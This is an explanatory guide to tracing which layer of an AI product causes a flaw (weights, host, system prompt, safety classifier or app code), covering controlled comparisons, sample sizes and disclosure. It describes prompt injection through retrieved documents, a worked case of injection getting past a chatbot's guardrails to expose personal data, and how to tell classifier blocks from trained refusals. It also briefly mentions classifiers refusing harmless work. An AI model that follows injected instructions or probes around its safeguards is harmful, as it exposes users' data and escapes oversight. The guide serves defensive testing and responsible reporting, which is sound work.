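# Finding which layer of an AI product a flaw lies in, and who should receive the report

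## The parts of an AI product and who controls each

Different organisations usually run the different parts of an AI product such as a chatbot. The central part is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece using billions of trained numerical parameters, called weights. Other software gives the model instructions, filters its input and output, looks up documents, carries out actions and displays the result. The model provider trains the weights, the host runs the model on its own servers, and the deployer builds a product on the model and offers it to users. One company can fill all three roles, as Anthropic does with its Claude app.

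When an AI product leaks a customer's record or gives dangerous instructions, the user sees only the final text, but the cause may lie in any of the parts or in how two of them combine. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot with a model from one organisation, hosting from another, and safety filters and company knowledge from a third. A change in one component affects the others, and there may be no party that sees the whole product. Cobbe and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), call this limit the "accountability horizon", because a company can see little beyond its contractual partners. Users know best what they use the system for, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, but may never hear of limitations that someone further up the chain has already found.

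### One request, step by step

Suppose an online furniture shop has a help chat on its website. The shop's programmers wrote the chat software, which uses a language model the shop rents through a cloud company. A customer asks whether a table can be returned after six weeks.

The shop's application code receives the question. It adds the earlier turns of the conversation, may trim them to a maximum length, and selects the model that will answer. Only the shop can change this code, and it can do so the same day. A tester can inspect any code that runs in the browser but can't see the code on the shop's server, and often can't see which model was selected.

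The code then searches the shop's files for passages about returns and adds them to the question, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The shop chooses which files the code searches, but many people may have written them, including suppliers, reviewers and web page writers. Anyone who can edit one of those texts can immediately change what the model reads, without the shop's knowledge. Prompt injection commonly happens this way, when someone hides instructions in a document and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A tester sees the retrieved passages only if the chat displays its references.

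The code places the system prompt, a block of instructions that the user normally never sees, above the question and the passages. The shop might use it to set the assistant's tone and rule out promises of refunds. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model provider sets baseline rules that nobody downstream can override, developers and deployers add their own within those limits, and users' stored preferences come last. One answer can therefore reflect instructions from several parties who cannot fully read one another's. Changing a system prompt only requires editing text, and Neumann and colleagues note that providers do it on short timescales, often as an improvised fix. Most providers keep their prompts confidential. Anthropic publishes some of its own, but its *System prompts* covers only one version per current model, for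 some chats with web search off. Updates to these published prompts do not apply to the Claude API, the programming interface through which other companies' software calls the model, so a shop that builds on the API works without them.

The assembled text now goes to the host. The host's settings include the exact model version, the software that runs it, the numerical precision of the weights, the longest input it accepts, and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The shop can set a few of these in its request. The host controls the rest and can change them at any time, with or without notice. Some differences between hosts are documented. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that use an older version of its tool for operating a computer on every platform except Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service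 for renting models, where the older tool still works.

Many services next run the input through a safety classifier, or guardrail, a separate automated system that can block a request, replace the answer or reroute the request to another model. The model provider, the host and the shop may each operate one. The operator can tighten or loosen it without changing the model's weights, so it is one of the quicker parts to change. The same weights can also come with different classifiers for different customers. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards. A customer who gets a refusal usually can't tell whether a classifier produced it, or whose classifier it was.

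The weights then generate the answer. If the model is closed, meaning its provider does not publish the weights, only the provider can change them, by further training, and it usually releases the result under a new name. Retraining a model is slow, but the models on offer change quickly. Between 22 September and 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and on 30 September it gave two months' notice that Sonnet 4.5 would leave its API. Once the model was gone, a tester who had recorded a failure of Sonnet 4.5 there could no longer repeat it by the same route. If a provider publishes the weights for download, anyone can keep a copy indefinitely or retrain it. An outsider can examine the whole published file but still not know whether a given host runs that file or an altered one.

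An output classifier may check the answer while the model is still generating it and stop it partway through. Anthropic's API distinguishes refusals that come before any output from those that come partway through, and can attach a category to them, such as "bio". The shop's programmers can see that category, but the customer sees only the message the shop has chosen to show.

Sometimes the model's output is a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up an order. The application performs the lookup and sends the result back, and the text passes through the host, the classifiers and the weights again. The shop decides which tools exist and whether the model can only read an order or also issue a refund. Other tools belong to the model provider. On 7 October 2026, to make data theft harder, Anthropic changed the tool that fetches web pages in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running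 AI agents. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. A tester who had found a leak through that tool on 6 October might have failed to reproduce it two days later, even with the same weights, system prompt and deployer's code.

Finally, the shop's code displays the answer. It may turn text into links and images, shorten it, or replace a refusal with an invitation to phone the shop. The customer sees only the result, with no sign of what the code removed.

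### Five common arrangements

The furniture shop is one of several arrangements. Testers reach the same model by different routes, called surfaces, and who controls each part depends on the surface.

| Arrangement | System prompt | Serving setup | Safety classifiers | Weights | Application, tools, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own chat app | Model provider; users may add preferences | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider; users may connect their own accounts |
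| Provider's API | The developer who calls it | Model provider, apart from options in the request | Model provider; the developer may add more | Model provider | The developer; the provider for its own built-in tools |
| Model rented through a cloud host | The cloud customer | The cloud company or the model provider, depending on the offer | Model provider, host or both; the customer may add more | Model provider | The cloud customer; sometimes the host for its own tools |
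| Open weights on a third-party host | The developer who calls it | The host | Whoever installs one; there may be none | Model provider for the original; anyone for a copy | The developer |
| Third-party app | The deployer, under any rules of the provider | Whichever host the deployer has chosen | Any of model provider, host and deployer | Model provider; the deployer can switch models | The deployer |

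People who receive reports need to know which row applies. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. People can reach Claude, for example, through a website, an API or a product that embeds it, such as the code editor Cursor. Most of the forms have a field for the model's name but either omit the other details or leave them to free text.

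The row for cloud hosts simplifies the most, because the company that sends the bill may not be the company that runs the model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Claude in two ways. On Bedrock, AWS operates the model. On the other service, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates the model and AWS supplies login, access control and billing. AWS calls this a third-party offering and leaves it outside its own compliance programmes. Google Cloud customers have had a similar choice since 22 October 2026, when Anthropic launched a version that it manages itself alongside the one that Google manages. On Microsoft's cloud, the operator depends on the model. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft operates the OpenAI models there, while Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic operates Claude, on either Microsoft's machines or its own.

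The choice also determines who has a record of a failed conversation. AWS processes customers' data on Bedrock and does not share it with Anthropic, so Anthropic presumably has no copy of conversations there. When Claude runs on Microsoft's machines, Anthropic keeps the content that its safety systems flag, for its own review.

The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses a finished AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists the Act's three roles as model provider, system provider and deployer. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model would normally be a system provider, not a deployer.

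### Flaw, vulnerability and incident

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw need not involve malice or have hurt anyone yet. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had earlier defined it as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The newer definition suits layered products better, since a provider, a host and a deployer can each have their own policy, and a product can break one while complying with another.

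A vulnerability is narrower than a flaw. Cattell and colleagues quote the CVE programme, which keeps numbered records of publicly known vulnerabilities and defines one as a weakness in software, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a crafted message can make the furniture shop's chat reveal another customer's address, the chat has a vulnerability, which is also a flaw. Giving worse advice to customers who write in dialect is a flaw too, but it would be hard to fit under the CVE definition. The same is true of a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, when it breaches no computer system.

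An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, gives the example of an airline whose chatbot misstated its policy on bereavement fares, with no attacker involved. According to CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), a Canadian court held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay the customer 812.02 dollars.

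One odd answer seldom proves a flaw. Cattell and colleagues point out that everyone expects machine-learning systems to make some mistakes, so a report of one spam message that got past a filter has little value, while a report of an easy way to get any message past it is very valuable. Some outputs, however, are unacceptable even once. Most cases fall between these extremes, and for them the failure rate matters more than any single transcript.

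### Disclosure with a single vendor

Software security has had a routine for handling reports for decades. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the person who finds a vulnerability privately tells those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases for many years. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, names five roles: finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator. The finder and the reporter are often the same person. "Deployer" has a third sense here, an organisation that has to install the fix. A coordinator is a neutral party who helps when the others cannot manage alone.

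For example, a researcher might discover that a certain web request opens a home router's settings without a password, and report this to the manufacturer. The manufacturer confirms the problem by repeating the steps, then ranks it against other work. Its engineers prepare a patch, which the researcher may test. The researcher and manufacturer then publish an advisory, ideally with a CVE record that names the affected versions, and the routers' owners install the update. They keep the flaw secret until the advisory is published so that attackers don't learn of it while owners have no defence. CERT/CC sums up the process as each participant repeatedly asking what to do with the knowledge and who else needs it, until no one has anything left to do or anyone left to tell.

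This simple form assumes that the product has one owner. CERT/CC recognises that many products do not, and its guide separately covers products that companies assemble from other organisations' components. Each layer of the furniture shop's chat has its own owner, but the customer who finds the leak deals only with the shop.

The routine also assumes a single version that the reporter and the vendor can both install and compare. Cattell and colleagues observe that most consumer models are closed online services, where users cannot see version numbers or reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. Even a visible model name is little help in identifying the version of a layered product, because the prompt, classifiers and tools can change separately. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in *Securing AI*, an early paper on the subject, that when a system adapts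 to each user, a vulnerability may exist in only one user's copy.

A manufacturer can close a hole in conventional software with a single patch to the code. For a model, Cattell and colleagues list the remedies as retraining it, altering its architecture or redefining its purpose. CSET warned that fixes for machine-learning systems are often partial and cost money or reduce performance, and advised people who disclose such flaws to put more weight on other protective measures. The owner of each layer can also apply a partial remedy. A shop that builds on the model, for example, can forbid a bad answer in its system prompt, and the complaint may stop, but the tendency remains in the weights and in every other product built on them.

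### CoSAI's layers and roles

Earlier schemes for dividing an AI product among its owners used three layers. At a 2024 symposium, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one with provider, application and user layers. *Reflections on NIST Symposium in September 2024, Part 2* (Huang, 2024) then matched those layers to the standard types of cloud service. CoSAI's framework, which its board approved on 26 May 2026, has five layers. It makes one party accountable for each component, so a single layer can list two parties.

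| CoSAI layer | What it covers | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Rules for use, staff training, compliance with the law of the sector | The organisation that uses the system |
| AI Information | Data, its classification and the controls on it | The organisation that uses the system; the model provider |
| AI Application | The product, its data connections and tools | The application developer; the agentic provider |
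| AI Platform | Running the model, fine-tuning, computing power | The cloud provider; the model provider |
| AI Model Provider | Training data, model development, model documentation | The model provider |

Eight roles go with the layers. Three of them are model providers, application developers and users. Data providers supply material for training or for use at run time. A governance role covers the risk officers and boards that set rules and check compliance. Agentic platform and framework providers supply the software developers use to build agents, which are systems that plan and use tools over several steps. Two roles cover what a tester would call the host. "AI model serving" runs the software that answers requests, and the "AI platform provider" supplies the infrastructure beneath it.

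Responsibility for each part depends on how much the customer rents. CoSAI uses the usual cloud categories of a finished application, a managed platform on which the customer builds, and bare machines. The customer is responsible for the system prompt on bare machines and on a platform, while the application's developer is responsible for it in a finished application. Responsibility for retrieved documents is divided the same way, except that the customer and provider share it on a platform. For prompts that direct an agent's tool calls, the customer is responsible on bare machines and the agentic provider is responsible on a platform. The model provider is responsible for built-in safety prompts in all three categories.

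CoSAI spreads safety classifiers across three layers. It puts content filtering under Information and model safety systems under Platform, and holds the model provider accountable for both. It puts an application's own safety systems under Application, where the developer is accountable.

CoSAI works through one case, in which a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for isolating customers from each other, which limits how far the damage can spread. The application developer is accountable for input checks, guardrails in the application, and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot had to classify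 the data, define which data the chatbot could reach, and keep an incident procedure ready.

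## Recording the failure and changing one layer at a time

CoSAI's chatbot case begins with a known cause, but a customer or researcher who sees a bad answer must work back to the cause from the answer alone. The usual method is controlled comparison, in which the tester repeats the same input with one layer changed and counts how often the failure returns. Because any layer may change in the meantime, the tester should write down the conditions of the first failure before trying anything else.

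### What to record before testing

| Record | What it rules out later |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier, copied character for character | A different model behind a similar name |
| Surface: website, phone app, API, cloud service or third-party product | A comparison between two products with different prompts or classifiers |
| Host and region | Another company's servers, or another country's version of the product |
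| Settings: temperature, reasoning effort, length limits, memory, web search, tools, and which of these the tester left at their defaults | A difference in settings that looks like a difference between layers |
| Date and time, with time zone | An update between two tests |
| Full transcript, with earlier turns, uploaded files, visible tool results, error messages and any session number | An earlier message or a file as the real trigger; a misremembered wording |
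| Number of attempts, including the ones that went well | A run of good or bad luck |

The identifier needs the most care because a name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. The name `chat-latest`, for example, is an alias, which points to whichever version the provider currently chooses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates to the model behind it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, so a tester who saw a failure under that name in September can't use it to reach the same model in December. Another alias, `gpt-5.6`, points to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family.

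According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every model identifier since the Claude 4.6 generation refers to one fixed set of weights, even if it contains no date. For older models, a short name such as `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change under the same identifier, and Anthropic writes that an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause if a stable identifier starts to behave differently. Outsiders have to take the company's word for this. If they accept it, a fixed identifier rules out a change of weights between two tests but not a change of classifier.

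The identifier's form also shows the route. On Amazon Bedrock, Claude identifiers begin with `anthropic.`, and some newer models need a further prefix such as `global.` or `us.`. On Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs the model itself, AWS's *Available models* lists the same plain identifiers as Anthropic's own API. Region matters because, according to Anthropic's model overview, a global endpoint (the address that receives the request) sends the request wherever there is capacity, while a regional one keeps it within a geographical area.

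A setting still has a value when the tester leaves it alone. On Claude Opus 4.8, for example, the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into an answer, is "high" unless the customer changes it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, doesn't accept a custom temperature, so testers can't turn down the randomness when they repeat a test.

The date of a failure can help explain why it later disappears. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in the way it encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The fix improved the models' image understanding without changing their names, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Some OpenAI responses also include a `system_fingerprint` field, which OpenAI describes as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration. When present, the fingerprint belongs in the record,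 because a new one under the same settings is a sign that something changed on OpenAI's side.

Companies that investigate their own products collect far more than outsiders can. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, examines failures of its customer-service agent. For each confirmed failure, Keeta gathers the complete conversation, the results of every tool call, the prompt, business rules and tool definitions that the model received, and any recent changes to these. An outsider can usually get little beyond the conversation, but the session number lets the company find the same conversation in its own logs. Longpre and colleagues include an optional field for this number in their reporting form, along with fields for reproduction steps and statistical evidence.

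### How many tries a comparison needs

A single failure may be enough to justify a report, but it reveals little about which layer is responsible. Suppose an app gives a bad answer one time in five. A tester sees it happen, sends the same question once through the provider's API, and gets a good answer. That is only weak evidence that the app is at fault, because an API that failed just as often would still give a good answer 80% of the time.

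Language models choose their words partly at random. Microsoft's documentation illustrates this with three requests for a story, all made with identical settings. A tester can often fix the seed, a number that determines the random choices, but OpenAI promises only "mostly deterministic" output even then. Safety failures vary too. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), repeated runs of the same prompt with the same settings produced some failures in every model.

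If each try fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in N tries is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

| Tries without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

If a failure doesn't appear in 50 tries, its true rate could still be near 6%. For 50 tries or more, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives almost the same figures as the table. The table can also be read from right to left to find how many tries are needed. For example, a failure with a true rate of 1% needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

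Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how much a short test misses. They sent 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to two small models, first five times each and then 150 times each in a separate run. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe answer in the five tries, but 790 of those produced at least one in the 150. With Gemma 3n E4B, the figures were 5,610 and 214. The overall share of unsafe answers hardly changed between the two runs, going from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen and staying at 0.63% for Gemma. A few tries on each of thousands of prompts can give a good average, but five tries are far too few to test the single prompt that a person reporting a flaw usually has.

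This kind of counting doesn't work for very rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes safety evaluations in which 2,000 runs of a model typically contain no failures, which gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs with a probability of one in a million, too rare to expect in an ordinary test.

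Published advice on sample size differs because some of it concerns the majority verdict and some concerns the failure rate. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single try of the model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 tries for 92.5% of prompts, and three tries were enough for 95% agreement. But a majority verdict would class a prompt as safe even if it failed in eight of 20 tries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimated the failure rate itself, and the estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 tries per prompt. Finding the layer where a flaw lies also requires the failure rate, so 50 tries per condition is a sensible start if the failure is common.

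Fifty tries per condition are too few if the failure is rare. If one condition produces no failures in 50 tries, the other must produce at least six in 50 before Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, puts the probability of such a gap by luck below 5%. If the app fails less often than about one time in eight, the tester needs more tries or an input that fails more often. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* uses access to the model's internals to make the failure more frequent, measures the higher rate, and works back to the original rate. A tester without that access can only try a more provocative wording. That wording may fail for a different reason, so the tester should repeat the decisive comparison with the original wording.

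The arithmetic is valid only if the tries are independent, and *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds* cautions that they aren't always. The tester should start a new conversation for each try, with memory switched off. Alternating between the conditions, one try of each in turn, also helps because an update during the test then affects all of them.

The tester should write down what counts as a failure before the first try, and whoever judges the answers should not know which condition produced them. Jiang and colleagues hide the model version and all earlier scores from their judges for this reason. Automated judges are a weak substitute for a person reading the answers. When Broadwater and Broadwater compared one with a person on 200 answers, the two agreed on 80%. The tester should count timeouts and empty replies separately, because a broken connection produces no answer to judge.

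### The comparison, step by step

The tester must keep the input the same throughout. If the failure came at the end of a long conversation, the tester should cut the conversation just before the first wrong answer and replay it from there. Jiang and colleagues cut their cases at the same point, because everything after the first error depends on a situation that a correct answer would not have created. If the first error came from a tool, they send the case to the tool's owners, even when the model made mistakes later.

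1. The app as shipped. The tester runs the input 50 times in the app where the failure appeared, from a fresh account if possible. This gives the rate against which all the other results count.

2. The provider's API with no system prompt. This removes the deployer's prompt, document search, tools, filters and display code all at once. If the failure continues at a similar rate, it doesn't need any of them. If it stops, at least one of them matters, but the result doesn't show which. An API is also not always as bare as it looks. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released "Healthcare" versions of several models, which combine a model with additional software for clinical questions, so a test of `gpt-6.2-sol-healthcare` covers more than the weights. The provider's own safety classifiers may also still be running.

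3. The API with the app's prompt rebuilt. The tester puts the app's system prompt back, copying it if the deployer has published it and reconstructing it from the app's behaviour if not. If the failure returns, the prompt contributes to it. If it doesn't, the tester can paste in the passages that the app had retrieved, then the tool results, one at a time. Once all the text is back and the failure still hasn't returned, suspicion falls on the application's code, on a classifier that the deployer runs, or on a mistake in the rebuilt prompt.

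4. A second host. The tester sends the same text, with the same explicit settings, to another company that offers the same model. This only makes sense if both run the same weights. An older edition of Anthropic's model list describes versions with the same date as "identical across all platforms", and for open-weight models the host should name the exact file. A clear difference then suggests the host's serving setup or classifiers, though small differences between hosts call for finer statistical methods than a count of failures.

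5. A second model. The tester keeps the prompt and the settings and changes only the model. If another provider's model fails just as often, the cause is probably something the two have in common, such as the prompt or a weakness widespread in language models. If the second model does well, the first one's weights are under suspicion, and so are its classifiers, because with a closed model both change together.

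6. A local copy, if the weights are open. On the tester's own computer there is no host and no classifier, and the tester controls the seed and can log everything. A failure that persists there comes from the weights and the text alone. The copy should have the same numerical precision as the published file, since people often compress models to fit smaller machines. With a closed model the procedure ends at step 5.

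After the last step, the tester should repeat the first. If the app's failure rate has changed, a layer probably changed during the test, and the results from different steps can no longer be compared.

In the next table, "often" means a failure rate close to the one that first raised concern, and "rarely" means a clearly lower one. The tester keeps the app's prompt when testing the second host, the second model and the local copy.

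| App | API, no prompt | API, app's prompt | Second host | Second model | Local copy | Likely layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| often | often | often | often | rarely | often | The weights of this model |
| often | often | often | often | often | often | A weakness that several models share, or a definition of failure that is too strict |
| often | rarely | often | often | often | often | The app's system prompt |
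| often | rarely | often | often | rarely | often | The prompt and this model in combination |
| often | often | often | rarely | either | rarely | The first host's serving setup or classifier |
| often | rarely | rarely | rarely | rarely | rarely | The application's code, retrieved text, tools or filter, or an error in the rebuilt prompt |
| rarely | often | rarely | rarely | either | rarely | The weights, with the app's prompt holding the failure down |

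Without a local copy, the first row means "weights or safety classifier", and telling them apart takes further tests. The last row describes a flaw that a tester found through the API but that customers of this app seldom encounter.

Results often don't fit any of these rows, as with a drop from 40% to 25%. Even people inside the company can't always find the cause. Jiang and colleagues rerun failures while varying the model, the prompt with its business rules, and the tools separately, and they label cases they can't resolve "multi-cause or unknown." They also warn against blaming whatever changed most recently, since a prompt edit made on the day of a failure didn't necessarily cause it.

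### An invented example with two causes

Suppose the furniture shop's help chat, which runs on model A, promises refunds that the shop doesn't give. The shop accepts returns within 30 days. The tester pastes this rule into every message, followed by a question from a customer who has had a table for six weeks. A failure is any answer that promises a refund. The shop has shared its system prompt, which includes an instruction to be generous and never disappoint a customer. The tester runs models A and B with and without the prompt, 50 times per combination. All the numbers are invented.

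| | With the shop's prompt | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 31 of 50: 62% (48% to 74%) | 2 of 50: 4% (1% to 13%) | 58 points |
| Model B | 5 of 50: 10% (4% to 21%) | 1 of 50: 2% (0.4% to 10%) | 8 points |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small counts. Each range covers the failure rates reasonably compatible with that result.

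A tester who only removed the prompt from model A would see the rate fall from 62% to 4% and blame the prompt. Another who kept the prompt and only replaced model A with model B would see it fall from 62% to 10% and blame the model. Both would have measured correctly. The four numbers together show that the prompt raises the failure rate by 58 percentage points in model A and by 8 in model B. The difference between those two effects is called the interaction:

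(62 − 4) − (10 − 2) = 50 percentage points.

Model B without the prompt has the lowest failure rate, 2%. Changing only the model adds 2 points, and adding only the prompt adds 8. If the two effects added up, model A with the prompt would fail 12% of the time. It fails 62% of the time, and the other 50 points appear only when model A is used with this prompt.

Blaming only the prompt or only the model is therefore incomplete. The same prompt causes far fewer failures in model B, and any other shop that asks model A to be generous may have the same problem, even if the furniture shop carefully rewrites its own instructions. The provider of model A, testing it without a prompt, would see two failures in 50 and might reasonably close the report as not reproducible. A useful report names the combination of prompt and model and gives all four counts.

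The standard error of the interaction is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/50 over the four cells, which is 8.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 33 to 67 points. That approximation is rough when a cell contains only one or two failures, but the interaction is still large if the four Wilson intervals are combined instead, which gives about 30 to 66 points.

The effect of the prompt on model B is much less certain. Five failures against one would turn up about one time in five even if the prompt made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates of 10% and 2%, the tester would need about 140 tries per cell.

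The two effects can also be compared using odds ratios. The prompt multiplies the odds of failure by about 39 in model A and about 5 in model B, so the effect is about seven times as large in A. But the interval around that estimate runs from about 0.5 to 100, because the two models had only three failures in total without the prompt. The data therefore don't establish an interaction on this scale. Percentage points are the better measure for a report because they correspond to the number of customers who get a wrong answer, but the tester should say which measure the report uses.

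Mistakes in judging the answers could distort the results more than chance. The whole example contains only 39 failures. If a judge disagreed with a careful reader on 20% of the 200 answers, as in Broadwater and Broadwater's check, 40 answers would have the wrong label.

Removing the whole prompt also doesn't show how a revised prompt would perform. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examines software that screens AI tool calls for prompt injection in several stages, and criticizes the practice of measuring each stage by removing it. Leaving a stage empty is different from putting a better component there. The shop won't run its chat without a prompt, so a third condition, with the same prompt minus the sentence about generosity, would be closer to the decision it has to make. If model A's rate then dropped to about 4%, the shop would know which sentence to change.

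Interactions like this one are also a recognised kind of failure in practice. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a preprint based on 150 production incidents, sorts 23 kinds of failure by the boundaries between components and concludes that combined systems fail in ways their parts do not. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Two layers with two versions each need four cells, or 200 tries at 50 per cell, while six layers need 64 cells and 3,200 tries. The step-by-step procedure can identify the two layers worth putting through the full four-cell test.

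### What an outside tester cannot settle

The hidden system prompt is usually the largest gap. A reconstruction may get the content right but the wording wrong, and a single sentence can matter, as in the shop's case. The tester learns much more if the rebuilt prompt reproduces the failure than if it doesn't, because a negative result may come from an error in the reconstruction. Some researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted objected to a form field that asked reporters for the responsible factor, since with a closed system a reporter may have no way to know whether training data or a prompt caused a flaw. They suggested making the field optional and asking for a best assessment. A report can likewise describe a flaw as "consistent with a problem in the prompt" when the evidence doesn't show that the prompt caused it.

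Access to the internals makes diagnosis easier but not certain. Over five rounds of retraining, Jiang and colleagues cut the rate of confirmed failures in their own model from 6.42% to 1.97%. Their comparison experiments varied the training method but not the diagnosis of causes, so the improvement doesn't show how often they picked the right cause.

Silent updates can invalidate even a careful test. Alternating between conditions protects against a change that affects all of them, but not against one that affects only the app or only one host. Answers also commonly vary somewhat even when both the seed and the fingerprint match, according to Microsoft's Spanish-language guide to reproducible output, *Más información sobre cómo usar la salida reproducible (versión preliminar)*.

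When an app routes requests between models, its failure rate may not match that of any single model. If half the requests go to a model that fails 60% of the time and half to one that fails 4% of the time, the app will fail about 32% of the time. A tester who compares that figure with each model's failure rate through its API may wrongly blame the app's own code. A service may also switch models partway, for example after a safety check. Many failures in one hour and none in the next can be a sign that requests are going to different places. Results can also differ between accounts, because companies often test new features on some users first.

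The provider's rules limit what a tester may repeat. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs automatic checks on agent work in its API that can stop a conversation for review. Conversations stopped this way belong with the timeouts in the count. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a programme that rewards reports of safety problems but does not cover jailbreaks. Tests that involve MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common way to connect models to outside tools, must follow the terms of the other companies involved.

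OpenAI's programme accepts reports of prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. An attack that worked in 31 of 50 attempts (62%) has a confidence interval that extends down to 48%, so a second run could easily come out closer to the threshold. The threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it is a poor measure of danger. An agent that reads a thousand pages a day would fall for an attack with a 10% success rate about a hundred times a day if every page carried it.

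Some failures should not be repeated. If the furniture shop's chat shows a stranger's address, one sighting is enough, because 50 more tries might expose 50 more customers and leave the tester holding data that no one had permission to collect. The safe way to measure such a leak is to open two accounts, put an invented address in one, and try to get it out through the other. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* explains that OpenAI's programme requires any victim account to be a test account that the researcher owns, and that testing must not put real accounts at risk. If the shop's chat can't be tested that way, the tester should stop and report the single case, with its date and session number.

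Longpre and colleagues note that possessing sexual images of children, or submitting them as evidence, may be a crime. A tester who encounters such images should therefore not try to reproduce the output or save a copy, and should contact the authorities that handle these cases.

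## Separating the weights from the safety classifier

When a closed model gives a bad answer or refuses a good question, the comparisons described above often narrow the flaw down only to the weights or the safety classifier, because an outside tester can't switch the classifier off. Both layers can produce the same apology, but they do so in different ways.

A trained refusal comes from the weights. The provider trains the model to decline certain requests, and the model writes its refusals as it writes any other text. The wording tends to vary between tries and often refers to what the user asked. A classifier instead scores the request, the answer or both against a list of forbidden subjects. If the score is too high, the user gets an error, a fixed sentence or an answer from another model. If the classifier checks the request first, the weights may never process it.

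A single layer can refuse a harmless question, and the tester wants to know which one did. A dangerous answer reaches the user only if the weights produce it and every classifier that checks it lets it through, so a report of a dangerous answer usually concerns at least two layers.

### Signs in the response

A model's API returns labelled fields along with the text, and some of these show whether a classifier acted. The signs below come from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and *Handle streaming refusals*, Google's *Safety and content filters* and *GenerateContentResponse*, and OpenAI's reference pages for its Chat Completions API.

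| Provider | Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `stop_reason` is "refusal", with a category such as "cyber" | A classifier stopped the request or the answer |
| Anthropic | Ordinary text that declines, with an ordinary stop reason | The weights |
| Anthropic | An error with a code in the 400s | A check on the input, including a copyright check |
| Anthropic | A `fallback` block, or a `fallback_message` entry in the usage record | A classifier declined and another model took over |
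| OpenAI | `finish_reason` is "content_filter" | OpenAI's filters left out some content |
| Google | `blockReason` under `promptFeedback`, and no answer | A filter blocked the prompt |
| Google | `finishReason` and `safetyRatings` attached to an answer | These fields report filtering of the output |

A block in Anthropic's API returns the code for a successful request, so a programmer who monitors only errors will miss it. The block's category can be cyber, bio, help with building competing AI models, extraction of the model's internal reasoning, or general harms. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of these five categories.

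The exception is the reasoning category, which usually results from a prompt that tells the model to write out its reasoning. This instruction may be in the deployer's system prompt or in a tool description. A customer who asks an innocent question could then get a refusal from the provider's classifier because of text the deployer wrote, and a report should mention both the classifier and that text.

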